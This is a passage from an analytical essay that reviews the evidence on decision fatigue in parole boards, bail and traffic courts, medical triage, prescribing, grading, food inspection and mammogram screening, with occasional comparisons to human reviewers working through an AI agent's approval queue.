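To find out how much this could matter, he simulated a judge who never tires or makes a mistake. The judge hears 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36% deserve a favorable ruling, the same share as in the real data. Each session lasts up to 60 minutes. If the next case would run past the limit, the judge takes a break and hears that case first in the next session. In one version, case times follow bell curves around the real averages of 7.37 and 5.21 minutes, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes.

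Suppose the judge has five minutes left. Only 12% of favorable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of unfavorable ones. Of every 100 cases that might come next, 36 are favorable and 64 are unfavorable, so about 4 favorable cases and 29 unfavorable ones would fit. Favorable cases therefore make up about 13% of those the judge hears, even though nothing about the judge has changed. The table applies the same calculation to other amounts of remaining time.

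| Minutes left | Favorable cases that fit | Unfavorable cases that fit | Favorable share of cases heard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 34% |
| 7 | 43% | 81% | 23% |
| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 6% |

Less time usually remains for cases later in the session, so the favorable share falls with position. The cases the judge postpones are disproportionately favorable and go first after the break, which raises the favorable share there to about 45%. Similarly, in the original regressions, the odds of a favorable ruling were about 18 times as high for the first case after lunch as for cases from the fourth onward in that session, while the third case had no clear advantage. Postponed cases could produce such a sudden drop, but gradual tiring wouldn't. The first case after the morning snack had a much smaller advantage, though, at about three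 times the odds.

The 13% figure depends heavily on the assumption that ruling times have standard deviations of 2 minutes, when the real ones were about 5 minutes. Glöckner also simulated skewed times with a more realistic spread, using Weibull distributions with a shape of 1.5 and scales of 8.2 minutes for favorable rulings and 5.8 for unfavorable ones. He reports similar conclusions. But with those times, 38% of favorable cases and 55% of unfavorable ones would fit into five minutes, so the favorable share would be 28%, and it would stay above 25% however little time was left. The mechanism is sound, but it probably explains less of the fall than the bell-curve simulation suggests.

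The simulated judge also has to guess how long the next case will take, which Danziger and colleagues say the real judges couldn't do. Glöckner thinks a rough cue, such as the amount of paperwork or the presence of a lawyer, would be enough. He also simulated a judge with no foresight, who stops only after a case has run past the limit. This judge's rulings showed no decline until Glöckner made two changes.

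The more important change was to leave out the end of each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done. They had omitted the last 5% of the data in each session from their graph to avoid drawing conclusions from very few cases. A case that runs past the time limit is always the last in its session, and it is likely to be long and therefore more likely to be favorable, so the cut removes more favorable rulings than unfavorable ones. When Glöckner made this cut and also let each ruling slightly resemble the one before it, the favorable share fell by roughly 15 percentage points. When the judge could guess how long cases would take, the cut made an existing fall steeper.

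Glöckner estimates that time management could account for a fall of 15 to 45 percentage points. He acknowledges that it can't easily explain why judges were so lenient at the start of the day, when they were unlikely to be hearing cases left over from the previous session.

### The size of the effect

When the share of favorable rulings falls from 65% to 5%, the odds against the prisoner increase 35-fold. Glöckner converts this into a standardized difference of d = 1.96. By comparison, the large multi-laboratory experiments on depletion found effects between 0.04 and 0.10.

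The psychologist Lakens argued in a 2017 blog post that an effect this large is impossible. At about d = 2, it is similar in size to the height difference between Dutch men and women, which averages about 13 centimeters and is obvious without a study. If a few hours without food impaired people this much, hospitals wouldn't schedule surgery before lunch and schools wouldn't hold classes then. Lakens also searched a large review of social psychology for effects of similar size. Most of the closest matches were nearly true by definition, such as the finding that leaders have charisma. In his view, readers should dismiss the parole result unless someone can explain how such a large effect could arise.

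This is a convincing argument that fatigue or hunger isn't the only cause of the curve, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect of fatigue. The figure of 1.96 compares the two extremes of the curve, and the order of prisoners, the timing of breaks and the missing 5% could all have added to a modest change in the judges.

### New rulings from the same parole boards

*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the original study, analyzed new data on 804 parole rulings from 82 days between 2005 and 2008. The share of requests granted fell from about 60% at the start of a session to around 30% late in it. With controls, each additional position in the session reduced the chance of parole by 1.38 percentage points, so the tenth prisoner was about 12 points less likely to get parole than the first (95% confidence interval about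 7 to 18 points).

The fall is about half the size of the original. Meier and colleagues suggest that this could be partly because they kept the last 5% of cases, which supports Glöckner's criticism of leaving them out.

In the new data, the first three prisoners in a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than later prisoners, and having a lawyer was associated with an 18-point higher chance of parole. Multiplied together, these differences could account for a gap of only about 3 points in parole rates between early and later prisoners. The downward trend appeared both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without.

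Meier and colleagues also tested Glöckner's explanation. If judges were postponing long cases until after the break, early cases in a session should take longer than late ones, but case length barely changed with position. Leaving out the first three or last three cases of each session weakened the trend but didn't remove it, and leaving out the last five minutes hardly changed it. Time management doesn't seem to be the main cause, at least in these rulings.

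The order in which prisoners were heard remains the weak point. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service set the order at random, while the 2011 paper attributed it to the arrival of attorneys. About 60% of the prisoners in the newer data had no attorney, so attorneys can't have determined the order for everyone. A 17-point difference in representation is also far too large to result from random ordering. The other 11 characteristics that Meier and colleagues checked didn't vary clearly with position. They calculate that unrecorded differences between prisoners would have to matter over three times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole trend. That is unlikely but possible, since they had no record of pending indictments or of what anyone said at the hearings.

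Meier and colleagues report that an unpublished reanalysis of the original data by Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2017) reproduced the decline and again found no link between a case's position and the prisoner's characteristics. But it also found that judges were more likely to grant parole if they had granted the previous request. This doesn't fit the fatigue explanation, because if granting parole is the more tiring choice, having just done it should make a judge less likely to do it again. A run of strong cases from the same prison or lawyer could explain why one grant tends to follow another, as could a judge's good mood.

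### Stricter judges or worse judgment

The parole studies measure leniency. Danziger and colleagues had no way to check which rulings were correct, so their data can't show whether judges became worse at telling suitable prisoners from unsuitable ones. The judges may have been too generous at the start of a session, too harsh at the end, or both.

A change in strictness alone could produce even the original curve. Suppose half the prisoners are suitable for release and the judge's ability to distinguish them from the others stays at d′ = 2 all day. If the threshold for refusing, c, drops from about 0.6 to −2.3, the share of requests granted falls from 65% to 5%. Of every 100 prisoners, the early judge wrongly refuses about 3 and wrongly releases 18, while the late judge wrongly refuses 45 and wrongly releases almost none. The late judge makes more mistakes, but someone who thinks a wrongful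 release is ten times as bad as a wrongful refusal would still prefer the late judge.

The 2011 study also counted postponements as unfavorable rulings. They made up almost half of that category, and postponed cases were reviewed again about a month later on average. A judge who postpones a case may just want more information. In an approval queue, this would be like counting every question to the agent as a rejection.

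Meier and colleagues had one measure of later outcomes, whether prisoners returned to prison by 2013, and about 42% did. Each later position in the session raised the chance of returning by about 1 percentage point. They conclude that early release itself reduces reoffending, by about 0.6 percentage points for every additional point in the chance of parole. If so, the extra refusals late in the session harmed both the prisoners and the public.

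The same numbers would appear if prisoners with a higher risk of reoffending tended to come later, for reasons missing from the files. Judges would then grant them parole less often, and more of them would return to prison. Even if Meier and colleagues are right about the cause, nobody knows what the refused prisoners would have done if released, so the data can't show how many refusals were correct.

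### Bail hearings and traffic courts

Studies of other courts have found smaller changes, and not always toward strictness. *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022) is by far the largest, covering 96,318 arraignments before 41 judges in a large American city. At these first hearings, a judge decides whether to release a defendant until the next court date or set a condition, usually bail. Few defendants could pay bail immediately, so setting it usually meant jail.

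Release rates fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 a.m., much like the parole curve. But the mix of cases also changed over the morning, including the share of felonies and the type of defense lawyer. After adjusting for such differences, Shroff and Vamvourellis estimated a fall of about 6 points between 10 a.m. and the 1 p.m. lunch break. The evening shift had a similar fall before dinner. After each meal, release rates stayed level until the end of the shift.

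Lunch made no detectable difference to the release rate, which was 0.5 percentage points higher in the half hour after lunch than in the half hour before, with a confidence interval from −2 to 3. This is a much better test of the effect of a break than the parole data provide, because lunch had a fixed time and judges generally couldn't postpone a difficult case until afterward. If judges had become stricter as they tired and lunch had refreshed them, release rates should have jumped at 2:15.

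Shroff and Vamvourellis also considered that the easiest choice for a tired judge might be to do what the prosecutor asked. In 39,157 cases with a recorded request, the rate at which judges agreed with prosecutors didn't change over a session. Agreeing may not have been the easiest choice, though, since judges released defendants without conditions in over 40% of the cases where prosecutors requested bail.

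*Tired Judges?* (Torres and Williams, 2022), a much smaller study of 284 bail hearings in two New Jersey jurisdictions, had mixed results. Case order and session length affected the amount of bail, and one judge engaged less with the proceedings as fatigue increased. Shroff and Vamvourellis note that the study found no effect on how often judges departed from the prosecutor's recommendation.

Other studies have found more leniency where the parole result would predict less. Meier and colleagues cite work by Plonsky and colleagues (2019) on asylum judges, who decided up to five cases a day and were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants. Mehmood, Seror and Chen studied hunger more directly in *Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India* (2023) and found that each additional hour of fasting raised acquittal rates by about 10%. Because Ramadan also has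 a religious meaning, the study doesn't isolate the effect of hunger, but its result counts against the idea that hungry judges are generally harsh.

The clearest support for a decline comes from traffic court. *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior* (Hemrajani and Hobert, 2024) examines all the traffic cases that courts in Pulaski County, Arkansas, closed in 2019 and 2020. At arraignments, judges dismissed about 30% of charges at the start of a session and under 18% at the end, with other factors held constant. The dismissal rate fell by about 3 percentage points per hour. Time in the session had no significant effect on fines.

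The order of these cases seems closer to random than in the parole hearings. Clerks called cases in the order they had processed them, except that school-age drivers could go ahead of others. The chief clerk and the attorneys on both sides said that neither the number nor the severity of the charges affected the order. Hemrajani and Hobert still can't tell who was getting tired or why. Prosecutors and defense attorneys also sit through the session, so the dismissal rate could fall because a defense attorney argues less hard in the third hour, even if the judge is no different.

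These arraignments are also the court hearings that most resemble an approval queue. They took a median of about one minute in the session that Hemrajani and Hobert observed, and confirming the charge was the default. Trials in the same courts took one to two hours, and their dismissal rate did not change significantly over a session. Hemrajani and Hobert had expected this difference, because trials have higher stakes and give judges more time to weigh the evidence. But they had only 1,793 charges from trials, against almost 15,000 from arraignments, so they could easily have missed a modest decline.

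## Nurses, doctors, graders and inspectors at work

Outside the courts, researchers have searched the records of hospitals, universities and health departments for a decline in decision quality. Some of these records cover millions of decisions, but a larger sample only narrows the margin of error and doesn't correct for differences between cases. If sicker people call a medical advice line in the evening, urgency ratings will be higher in the evening whether the records cover ten thousand calls or ten million.

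### A registered test on a Swedish advice line

The best-designed of these studies is by Andersson and colleagues, who fixed their plan before they had access to the data. The nurses they studied rate how soon each caller needs to see someone in person, on a five-step scale from waiting to going immediately.

Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would rely more on their defaults, meaning the rating each nurse most often gives to a type of call, such as chest pain. A reviewer in an approval queue does the same when they approve a package installation because they have approved nearly all the others. Andersson and colleagues also predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, because sending a caller to a doctor is safe and takes fewer questions than confirming that the caller can wait.

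They tested both predictions by comparing morning and afternoon nurses while the shifts overlapped, and by comparing the calls just before a break with the calls just after it. The second comparison included only breaks of 8 to 40 minutes where the nurse took at least five calls on each side, with no more than five minutes between calls.

The study's headline figure is 231,076 calls, but its tests used far fewer. Nurses gave an urgency rating to 143,970 of the 160,357 patient calls received during the study period. Only a small share of the rated calls fell in the overlap or around a suitable break.

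| Comparison | Outcome | Calls | Estimated effect of fatigue (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlapping shifts | Default rating | 6,158 | Odds multiplied by 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
| Overlapping shifts | Urgency | 9,648 | d = 0.05 (0.00 to 0.10) | 22 |
| Before and after breaks | Default rating | 2,779 | Odds multiplied by 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |
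| Before and after breaks | Urgency | 3,794 | d = −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 |

A Bayes factor of 22 means the data are 22 times as likely if fatigue has no effect as if it has an effect in the predicted direction. The estimates around breaks were in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

The factor of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it depends on how large an effect the alternative hypothesis expects. Andersson and colleagues used a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, for a rating that runs only from 0 to 4. A small effect fits that hypothesis badly just because it is small. With a standard deviation of d = 0.2 instead, which is the size of effect they designed the study to detect, the same result favors fatigue by about 1.4 to 1, or hardly at all. (The approximate two-sided factor in favor of an effect is √[s²/(s² + τ²)] × exp[z²τ²/(2(s² + τ²))]. Here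 s = 0.038 is the standard error, z = 0.071/0.038, and τ is the standard deviation of the bell curve, 10 in one case and 0.28 rating points in the other. The one-sided factor is just under twice as large.)

The estimate for urgency in the overlap is equivalent to a tired nurse raising one call in 14 by one step, or one call in seven at the top of the interval. For defaults, a nurse who chose the usual rating for half of all calls when fresh would choose it for 52% when tired, or 55% at the top of the interval. The study by Andersson and colleagues therefore gives good evidence against a large effect, but a small one could easily exist. They set out to detect an effect half the size of one reported in an earlier study of an orthopedic clinic by Persson and colleagues, in which the share of patients scheduled for surgery fell from about 40% to 20% over half a day.

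Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls around 8 a.m., 19.3% around 6 p.m. and 21.1% around midnight. Almost all of this difference disappeared when fresh and tired nurses took calls from the same pool at the same time. The callers change over the day, partly because ordinary clinics close. A comparison by time of day alone, of the kind many earlier papers relied on, could easily have led to the opposite result, that nurses become more cautious as they tire.

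Andersson and colleagues list several limits. The nurses work for one organization and use software that guides them through the caller's symptoms, which may help a tired nurse judge calls. The researchers did not ask the nurses how tired they were, and they inferred breaks from gaps between calls, so half an hour of paperwork could count as rest. Since the calls have no known right answers, tired nurses could have rated some too high and others too low without changing the average.

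The work is also much slower than approving an agent's requests. The nurses handled about 21 calls in a typical shift of six to eight hours, with a lunch break and one or two shorter breaks. Even the tired nurses in the overlap had made only about 26 decisions, while a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request makes 30 in 15 minutes.

### Why 45% of tests is hard to interpret

Many other medical studies report decision fatigue. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, searched eight databases and found 82 relevant publications, 72 of them quantitative. Significant effects appeared in 45% of the quantitative tests for decision fatigue. These effects involved diagnosis, test ordering, prescribing and treatment.

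The 45% figure doesn't show whether fatigue affects these decisions. It is well above the 5% or so expected by chance, but fatigue need not be the cause. The figure would be the same if fatigue had no effect and nearly half the studies compared mornings with afternoons, when the patients differ. The tests that found no significant effect don't rule fatigue out either, because it could affect every one of these decisions and still produce that figure if each test had only a 45% chance of detecting it. Selective publication could also raise the figure, though it would have to be extreme to do so alone. If there were no real effects, about five of 100 tests would be significant, and researchers would have to leave all but six of the other 95 unpublished to reach 45%.

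A count also gives every test the same weight. The Swedish time-of-day pattern, based on 125,587 calls, would count as one result for decision fatigue, and the much better comparison of overlapping shifts would count as one against it. A count doesn't show how large the effects were either. The review found that studies defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it poorly, so the significant results may not all be about the same thing.

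### Prescriptions, sick leave and hospital admissions

In one of the larger prescribing studies, the predicted effect of fatigue depended on the drug. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, analyzed 262,456 appointments with 2,909 Australian family doctors. They assumed that prescribing is the easy choice for drugs that doctors tend to overprescribe, such as antibiotics, because the patient often wants the drug and refusing takes an explanation. For drugs that doctors tend to underprescribe, such as statins, they assumed the easy choice is to do nothing. They therefore predicted that tired doctors would prescribe more of the overprescribed drugs and less of the underprescribed ones.

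| Drug | Predicted change over the day | Change in odds after 15 more patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Antibiotics | More | 9% higher |
| Opioids | More | No significant change |
| Benzodiazepines (sedatives) | More | 6% lower |
| Statins (for cholesterol) | Less | 21% lower |
| Osteoporosis drugs | Less | 25% lower |

Three of the five predictions held, and the same three results appeared in records from a decade earlier. The changes are small in absolute terms. At the average rate, 9% higher odds of getting an antibiotic means that about 13 patients in 100 get one instead of 12.

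Patients don't arrive in random order, which weakens the study. Maier and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and other characteristics of patients and doctors, but not for the reason for the visit. Retired people who need a repeat prescription for statins may book morning appointments in advance, while someone who develops a sore throat that day takes whatever is left in the afternoon. This would lead to more antibiotic prescriptions and fewer statin prescriptions later in the day even if the doctors never tired. Repeating the analysis with older data can't rule out this explanation, because patients probably booked similarly a decade earlier.

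In *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026) partly avoided this problem by looking at antibiotics for a single diagnosis. They studied two million visits to Israeli military clinics. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to 9.7% of patients with upper respiratory infections at 8 a.m. and 8.8% at 4 p.m., so the rise found in Australia didn't appear. This doesn't refute the Australian result, because the patients were soldiers rather than the general public, but it is what one would expect if a changing mix of illnesses caused the rise.

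Referrals for back X-rays didn't change over the day either. Gutman and colleagues chose both of these outcomes because earlier research suggested they were sensitive to decision fatigue. They still concluded that fatigue influenced the doctors, because sick leave fell from 12.4% of visits at 8 a.m. to 8.0% at 4 p.m., and emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0%. They attribute these changes to tired doctors choosing what suits the army. But a soldier who wakes up too ill to work has good reason to come first thing in the morning, and the analysis didn't adjust for how ill the patients were. It is also hard to think of a pattern in these five outcomes that would have counted against the hypothesis.

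Emergency departments provide a better comparison, because patients arrive unpredictably and go to whichever doctor is available. Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking versus Doing*, used two years of records from a San Francisco hospital to study how much a doctor had to deal with at once. They predicted each case's complexity from information recorded before the doctor got involved, then added up the predicted complexity of the other patients the doctor was treating over a 90-minute window.

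Doctors ordered 19% more of the 25 most common tests and 16% fewer of the rarer, more targeted tests when their load was in the top fifth than when it was in the bottom fifth. They were also 28% more likely to admit a similar patient in the busiest tenth of moments than in the least busy tenth. The extra patients they admitted were healthier than those they usually admitted, which suggests that busy doctors used admission as a precaution when they hadn't had time to work out what was wrong. Orders for medication, which take less thought, didn't change with load.

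This is good evidence that professionals think less about each case when they have too many open at once. It doesn't show that the hundredth decision is worse than the first, because Handel and colleagues controlled for time into the shift and earlier workload, so their main result reflects the load at the time of each case. A reviewer with 200 requests waiting may feel a similar pressure, but it would be greatest at the start and ease as they worked through the queue.

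### Thirty million grades

Grading is closer to an approval queue, because one person works through a pile of similar items, often in an order set by software. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li studied grading at a large American university that uses Canvas, software for submitting and grading student work. They started with 30 million human-graded submissions and kept about 10 million after removing unsuitable assignments, such as those marked only pass or fail.

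Submissions that a grader marked 51st to 60th scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten, after adjustment for the student's earlier grades and many other characteristics. The comments on them were also 0.13 standard deviations more negative and 0.08 standard deviations less polite, even when the score was the same.

Canvas sorts submissions by surname unless the grader changes the setting, so students with surnames late in the alphabet are usually graded near the end of the queue. Pei and colleagues found that these students got lower marks when graders followed the alphabet than when they graded in no particular order. Some graders worked from Z to A, and then students with early surnames got lower marks. Differences between the students can't easily explain this reversal, though the graders chose their own direction.

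The surname effect is small. The draft's text gives it as about 0.15 standard deviations, but its graph runs only to 0.02 in either direction. The graph is more plausible, because submissions under surnames starting with U to Z were on average only about nine places further back than those under A to E. If being 50 places further back lowers a grade by 0.2 standard deviations, nine places should lower it by about 0.04. KQED, a public broadcaster, reports a gap of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale.

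Lower marks aren't necessarily less accurate. A grader who has read 40 essays knows the common mistakes and may catch some they missed in the first ten. To find out whether grading quality declined, Pei and colleagues counted the students who complained about a mark or asked for a regrade, identifying their comments by keywords such as "regrade" and "score". These comments were more common for submissions graded later.

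Pei and colleagues compared students with the same score, because people complain about low marks whether or not the marks are fair. This helps, but it doesn't show that graders became worse at telling good work from bad. Suppose graders take three points off everyone they grade late. A student graded late who gets an 85 deserved an 88, and so has more reason to complain than a student graded early who deserved the 85. A change in strictness alone would therefore produce more complaints at the same score. Harsher comments could also provoke complaints about accurate marks. Students who got too many points rarely ask for a regrade, so the measure misses most marks that are too high.

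Pei and colleagues worked out the grading order from the latest time at which a grader entered or changed each mark. If a student complains and the grader changes the mark a week later, that submission moves to the end of that order, so complaints would cluster at late positions even if the original grading had been equally good throughout. Comparing surnames largely avoids this problem, but the differences in complaints were at most a few hundredths of a percentage point and were clear for only some groups of surnames.

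The evidence for a fall in marks is stronger than the evidence for a fall in grading quality, but fatigue may not be the cause. Position is a submission's place in the grading order for the whole assignment, not for a single sitting, so the 51st essay could be the first one graded after a night's sleep. A grader who starts out generous and becomes stricter as they learn what the class can do would produce the same decline. Shuffling the submissions would keep students with late surnames from being consistently disadvantaged, but whoever was graded last would still tend to get lower marks.

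### Food inspections

Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, found that food-safety inspectors became more lenient over a day's inspections. Across 12,017 inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey, each additional inspection in a day reduced the number of violations recorded by about 3%. The average inspection turned up 2.4 violations, so an inspector would record about 0.3 fewer on the fifth inspection of the day than on the first. Only 9% of inspections were the fourth of the day or later.

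To rule out differences between restaurants, Ibanez and Toffel compared visits by the same inspector to the same establishment on different days. They also checked whether inspectors left cleaner places until last, and found almost no relationship between the number of violations on the previous visit and an establishment's place in the day's schedule. The slight tendency was to leave dirtier places until later. Conditions might still improve during the day, but the inspectors they interviewed thought kitchens were more likely to get dirtier as more customers came through.

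There is no independent list of the violations in each kitchen. Ibanez and Toffel assume that inspectors miss violations but never invent them, because inspectors need evidence for each one. If they are right, recording fewer violations in equally dirty kitchens means a lower catch rate, but without false alarms there is no way to tell whether inspectors stopped noticing problems or noticed them and let them go. Both are plausible, since checking a walk-in freezer takes effort and so does arguing with the owner about a violation.

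Inspectors also recorded 5% fewer violations when a visit was likely to keep them past their usual finishing time. This was in addition to the effect of earlier inspections, and wanting to go home explains it at least as well as tiredness. Emergency doctors have a similar motive. Chan studied their behavior around the end of a shift and estimates that, in the hour after they would normally finish, they are willing to spend hospital resources worth about eight times their market wage to protect their free time. A reviewer with 30 requests left at the end of the day might approve them quickly for the same reason, even if they aren't tired.

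Each violation at one establishment also raised the number recorded at the next by 1.5%, and a place that had clearly become worse since its last inspection raised it by 8%. A place that had improved had no effect. The loan officers in the earlier study by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue did the opposite, becoming less likely to approve an application after approving one. Ibanez and Toffel suggest that a bad kitchen puts inspectors in a worse mood and makes them expect more problems. An inspector being strict that week could produce the same pattern, but would less easily explain why places that had become worse had a different effect from places that had improved.

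### Why the results point in different directions

| Record | What determines the order | Closest thing to a right answer | Later decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swedish advice line | Practically random within the overlap | None | No clear change |
| Australian family doctors | Appointment times | None | More antibiotics, fewer statins and osteoporosis drugs |
| Israeli military clinics | Appointment times | None | Less sick leave, more emergency referrals |
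| University grading | Mostly surnames | Complaints from students | Stricter |
| Food inspections | Due dates and travel | Other visits to the same establishment | More lenient |

The easiest answer differs from job to job. An inspector saves effort by recording nothing, whereas a nurse can save effort by sending the caller to a doctor. A general tendency to choose the easiest answer would therefore make inspectors more lenient and nurses more cautious. Researchers need to say in advance which answer is easiest, as Andersson and colleagues did. Graders usually have to find a mistake, and often explain it, before taking points off, so tired graders should become more generous. Pei and colleagues found the opposite, which is another reason to suspect that graders were adjusting their standards rather than tiring.

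Feedback could also push people in different directions. A restaurant owner may dispute a violation on the spot or threaten to sue, but nobody complains about a violation the inspector missed. Students complain when their marks are too low, which should discourage strictness, though a grader usually hears them only after finishing the pile. Someone reviewing an agent's requests is in much the same position as the inspector. Rejecting a sound request stops the work, and a colleague may ask why, but the reviewer may not learn that they approved a harmful one until weeks later, if ever.

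Nurses and graders also differ in how much they control their pace. The nurses had a caller on the line who kept providing new information and would notice if they stopped listening. Their calls didn't get consistently shorter with fatigue. Morning nurses spent roughly 17 seconds less per call than afternoon nurses when their shifts overlapped, but nurses approaching a break spent slightly longer than those who had just had one. A grader can skim an essay without anyone knowing. Pei and colleagues excluded assignments that graders had marked in less than five seconds per submission on average, so their results don't cover the fastest and perhaps most careless work, which nothing in an approval queue prevents.

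Of these jobs, food inspection is the most like approving requests, because in both the reviewer looks for faults and finding one creates more work. But the 3% fall per inspection is hard to apply to a long queue. Inspections took about an hour each, so it is also a fall of about 3% per hour of inspecting. At 30 seconds per request, a reviewer reaches request 101 after 50 minutes. If the decline depends on time spent working, the share of harmful requests they catch would have fallen by less than 3% by then. It would have fallen by 96% if the decline depends on the number of decisions and continues at the same rate. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, the final version of Ibanez and Toffel's paper, measured fatigue by the time an inspector had already spent inspecting that day and still found a decline. But inspectors do so few inspections in a day that the time spent and the number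 completed rise almost together.

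## Mammograms read in batches

Data from breast screening fill most of the gaps in the records of nurses, graders and inspectors. An expert called a reader examines one woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts), decides whether to recall her for further tests, and goes on to the next woman, sometimes more than a hundred times in a sitting. In England, the median decision takes 36 seconds and about 1% of the women have cancer, so the pace and prevalence are close to those of the overnight approval queue. Researchers know which women turned out to have cancer, so they can calculate a catch rate. In a trial with more than a million women, a computer also randomized the reading order.

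### Two readers working in opposite directions

In England two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and a third reader or a panel settles any disagreement. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested whether the two readers would find more cancers if they went through each batch in opposite orders. Their trial, CO-OPS, ran for a year at each of 46 screening centers and covered 1,194,147 women in 37,688 batches, with a median of 35 women per batch. Each batch held the mammograms taken on one machine in one day. Just before a reader opened a batch, the software randomly assigned the two readers to the same order or opposite orders. In some same-order batches both readers worked backward, so a reader going backward couldn't tell which group the batch was in.

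If vigilance fades along a batch, two readers who use the same order are least vigilant for the same women. Suppose each reader misses 10% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 30% in the second half, and the readers' misses are independent. If they use the same order, both readers miss the same cancer 1% of the time in the first half and 9% in the second, or 5% overall. If they use opposite orders, every woman gets one fresh reader and one tired reader, and both miss her cancer 3% of the time.

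The pairs found cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order, a difference of 0.01 percentage points (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04). Readers disagreed about 3.43% of women in the opposite-order group and 3.48% in the same-order group. Opposite orders should also have produced more disagreements, since a fresh reader would flag cancers that a tired one had missed.

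This comparison is a weaker test of fading vigilance than its size suggests. In the example, the gain from opposite orders is half the square of the difference between the two miss rates, so a small decline barely affects the pair's results. If each reader's catch rate fell from 90% in the first half of a batch to 85% in the second, opposite orders would catch only one more cancer in every 800. The top of the trial's confidence interval corresponds to about 4% more cancers, which would require a fall of about 30 percentage points under the same assumptions. The trial is therefore good evidence against a steep decline within short batches, but it could easily have missed a mild one.

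The first reader's odds of finding a cancer were nearly the same at the 40th case in a batch as at the first case (odds ratio 0.99, interval 0.93 to 1.05). But the share of women whom that reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. Differences between the women explained some of this fall, since adjusting for age and previous attendance reduced the drop in the odds of recall from 17% to 11%.

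### Two hundred cases without a break

Forty cases take only 20 to 30 minutes, and readers often go straight from one batch to the next. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore joined consecutive batches in their 2024 analysis of the trial's data and counted how many cases a reader had examined since the last gap of at least 20 minutes. By then they also knew which women had later developed symptoms and been diagnosed. Screening had found cancer in 8,761 of the 1,069,566 women, and another 2,046 were diagnosed within three years. Some of those later cancers had probably not been visible at screening, so they aren't all misses. The analysis used only the first reader's decisions because at most centers the second reader could look up what the first had decided.

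The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.99% at the 40th case, 3.69% at the 100th and 3.24% at the 200th. Readers also sped up, from a mean of 73.7 seconds per woman to 60.6 seconds at the 100th case and 55.1 at the 200th. The catch rate did not change significantly.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that accuracy improved with time on task. The share of correct decisions did rise, but when 1% of the women screened have cancer, that share can rise just because readers become more reluctant to recall women.

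The cancer detection rate may not have stayed constant either. The study's model estimates that every five additional cases multiply the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998. Over 200 cases, this compounds to a fall of about 8% in the number of cancers found, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

A fall of 8% in the catch rate is about what a change in threshold alone would produce. If a reader at first catches 75% of cancers and wrongly recalls 3.9% of healthy women, their sensitivity (d′) is 2.4 and their threshold (c) is 0.54. If c rises to 0.73 and d′ stays the same, false alarms fall to 2.6% and the catch rate falls to 69%. With 1% of women having cancer, the overall recall rate would fall from about 4.6% to 3.3%, which is close to the observed change.

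Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also favor this explanation. When they calculated d′ and c for early and late cases, c rose and they found no change in d′. They borrow the two-part account of errors on rare targets and propose that the higher threshold and the shorter search also develop during a session. The faster reading is consistent with a shorter search. However, a small improvement in discrimination with a truly flat catch rate would fit the data about equally well.

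### Could the cases or the readers explain it?

Recall rates and reading times fell over the session whichever end of the list readers started from, so the declines can't be due to differences between women who came to the clinic early in the day and those who came later.

Differences between readers could also create a false trend. If readers who work quickly and recall few women choose longer sessions, they will account for most of the late cases, and the average recall rate will fall with position even if no individual reader's rate changes. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues repeated the analysis using only sessions that reached a given length, so that the same readers contributed to the early and late positions. The recall rate still declined at every length they tried. They had excluded cases read out of order, in case readers were putting difficult mammograms aside, but including these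 cases made no difference.

The selection effect from readers choosing when to stop is harder to remove. A reader who notices their attention slipping can stop at case 80, so only sessions where the reader felt able to continue include a case 200. The results describe people who can take a break whenever they like, and may not apply to someone who has to clear a queue before a meeting.

Readers recalled women more often after a short break than just before it, but less often than at the start of the day. In the first session after at least eight hours away, the recall rate started at about 5% and fell to 3.5% by the 200th case. When every gap of 20 minutes or more counted as a break, the rate started at 4.7% and fell to 3.2%.

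Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting readers examine up to 200 women without interruption if they wish, since this reduces unnecessary recalls. Whether this is good advice depends on how many cancers the avoided recalls would have found. In the example above, the reader at the end of the session wrongly recalls 13 fewer women per 1,000 than at the start and misses 0.6 more cancers, or one additional missed cancer for every 21 false alarms avoided. Many people would reject that trade-off. If the catch rate really is flat, readers can avoid those false alarms without missing more cancers.

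### A small decline in Norway

Records from Norway's screening program seem to contradict the English result. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analyzed 2.9 million readings of mammograms from 610,104 women by 148 radiologists. The radiologists score each mammogram from 1 to 5 for suspicion and discuss any that scores above 1 with colleagues. They flagged 4.0 cancers per 1,000 readings at the 10th position in a batch and 3.8 at the 100th, while false alarms fell from 5.4% of readings to 4.6%.

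Backmann and colleagues published catch rates and false alarm rates for positions up to 300. The formulas of signal detection theory convert these rates to d′ and c.

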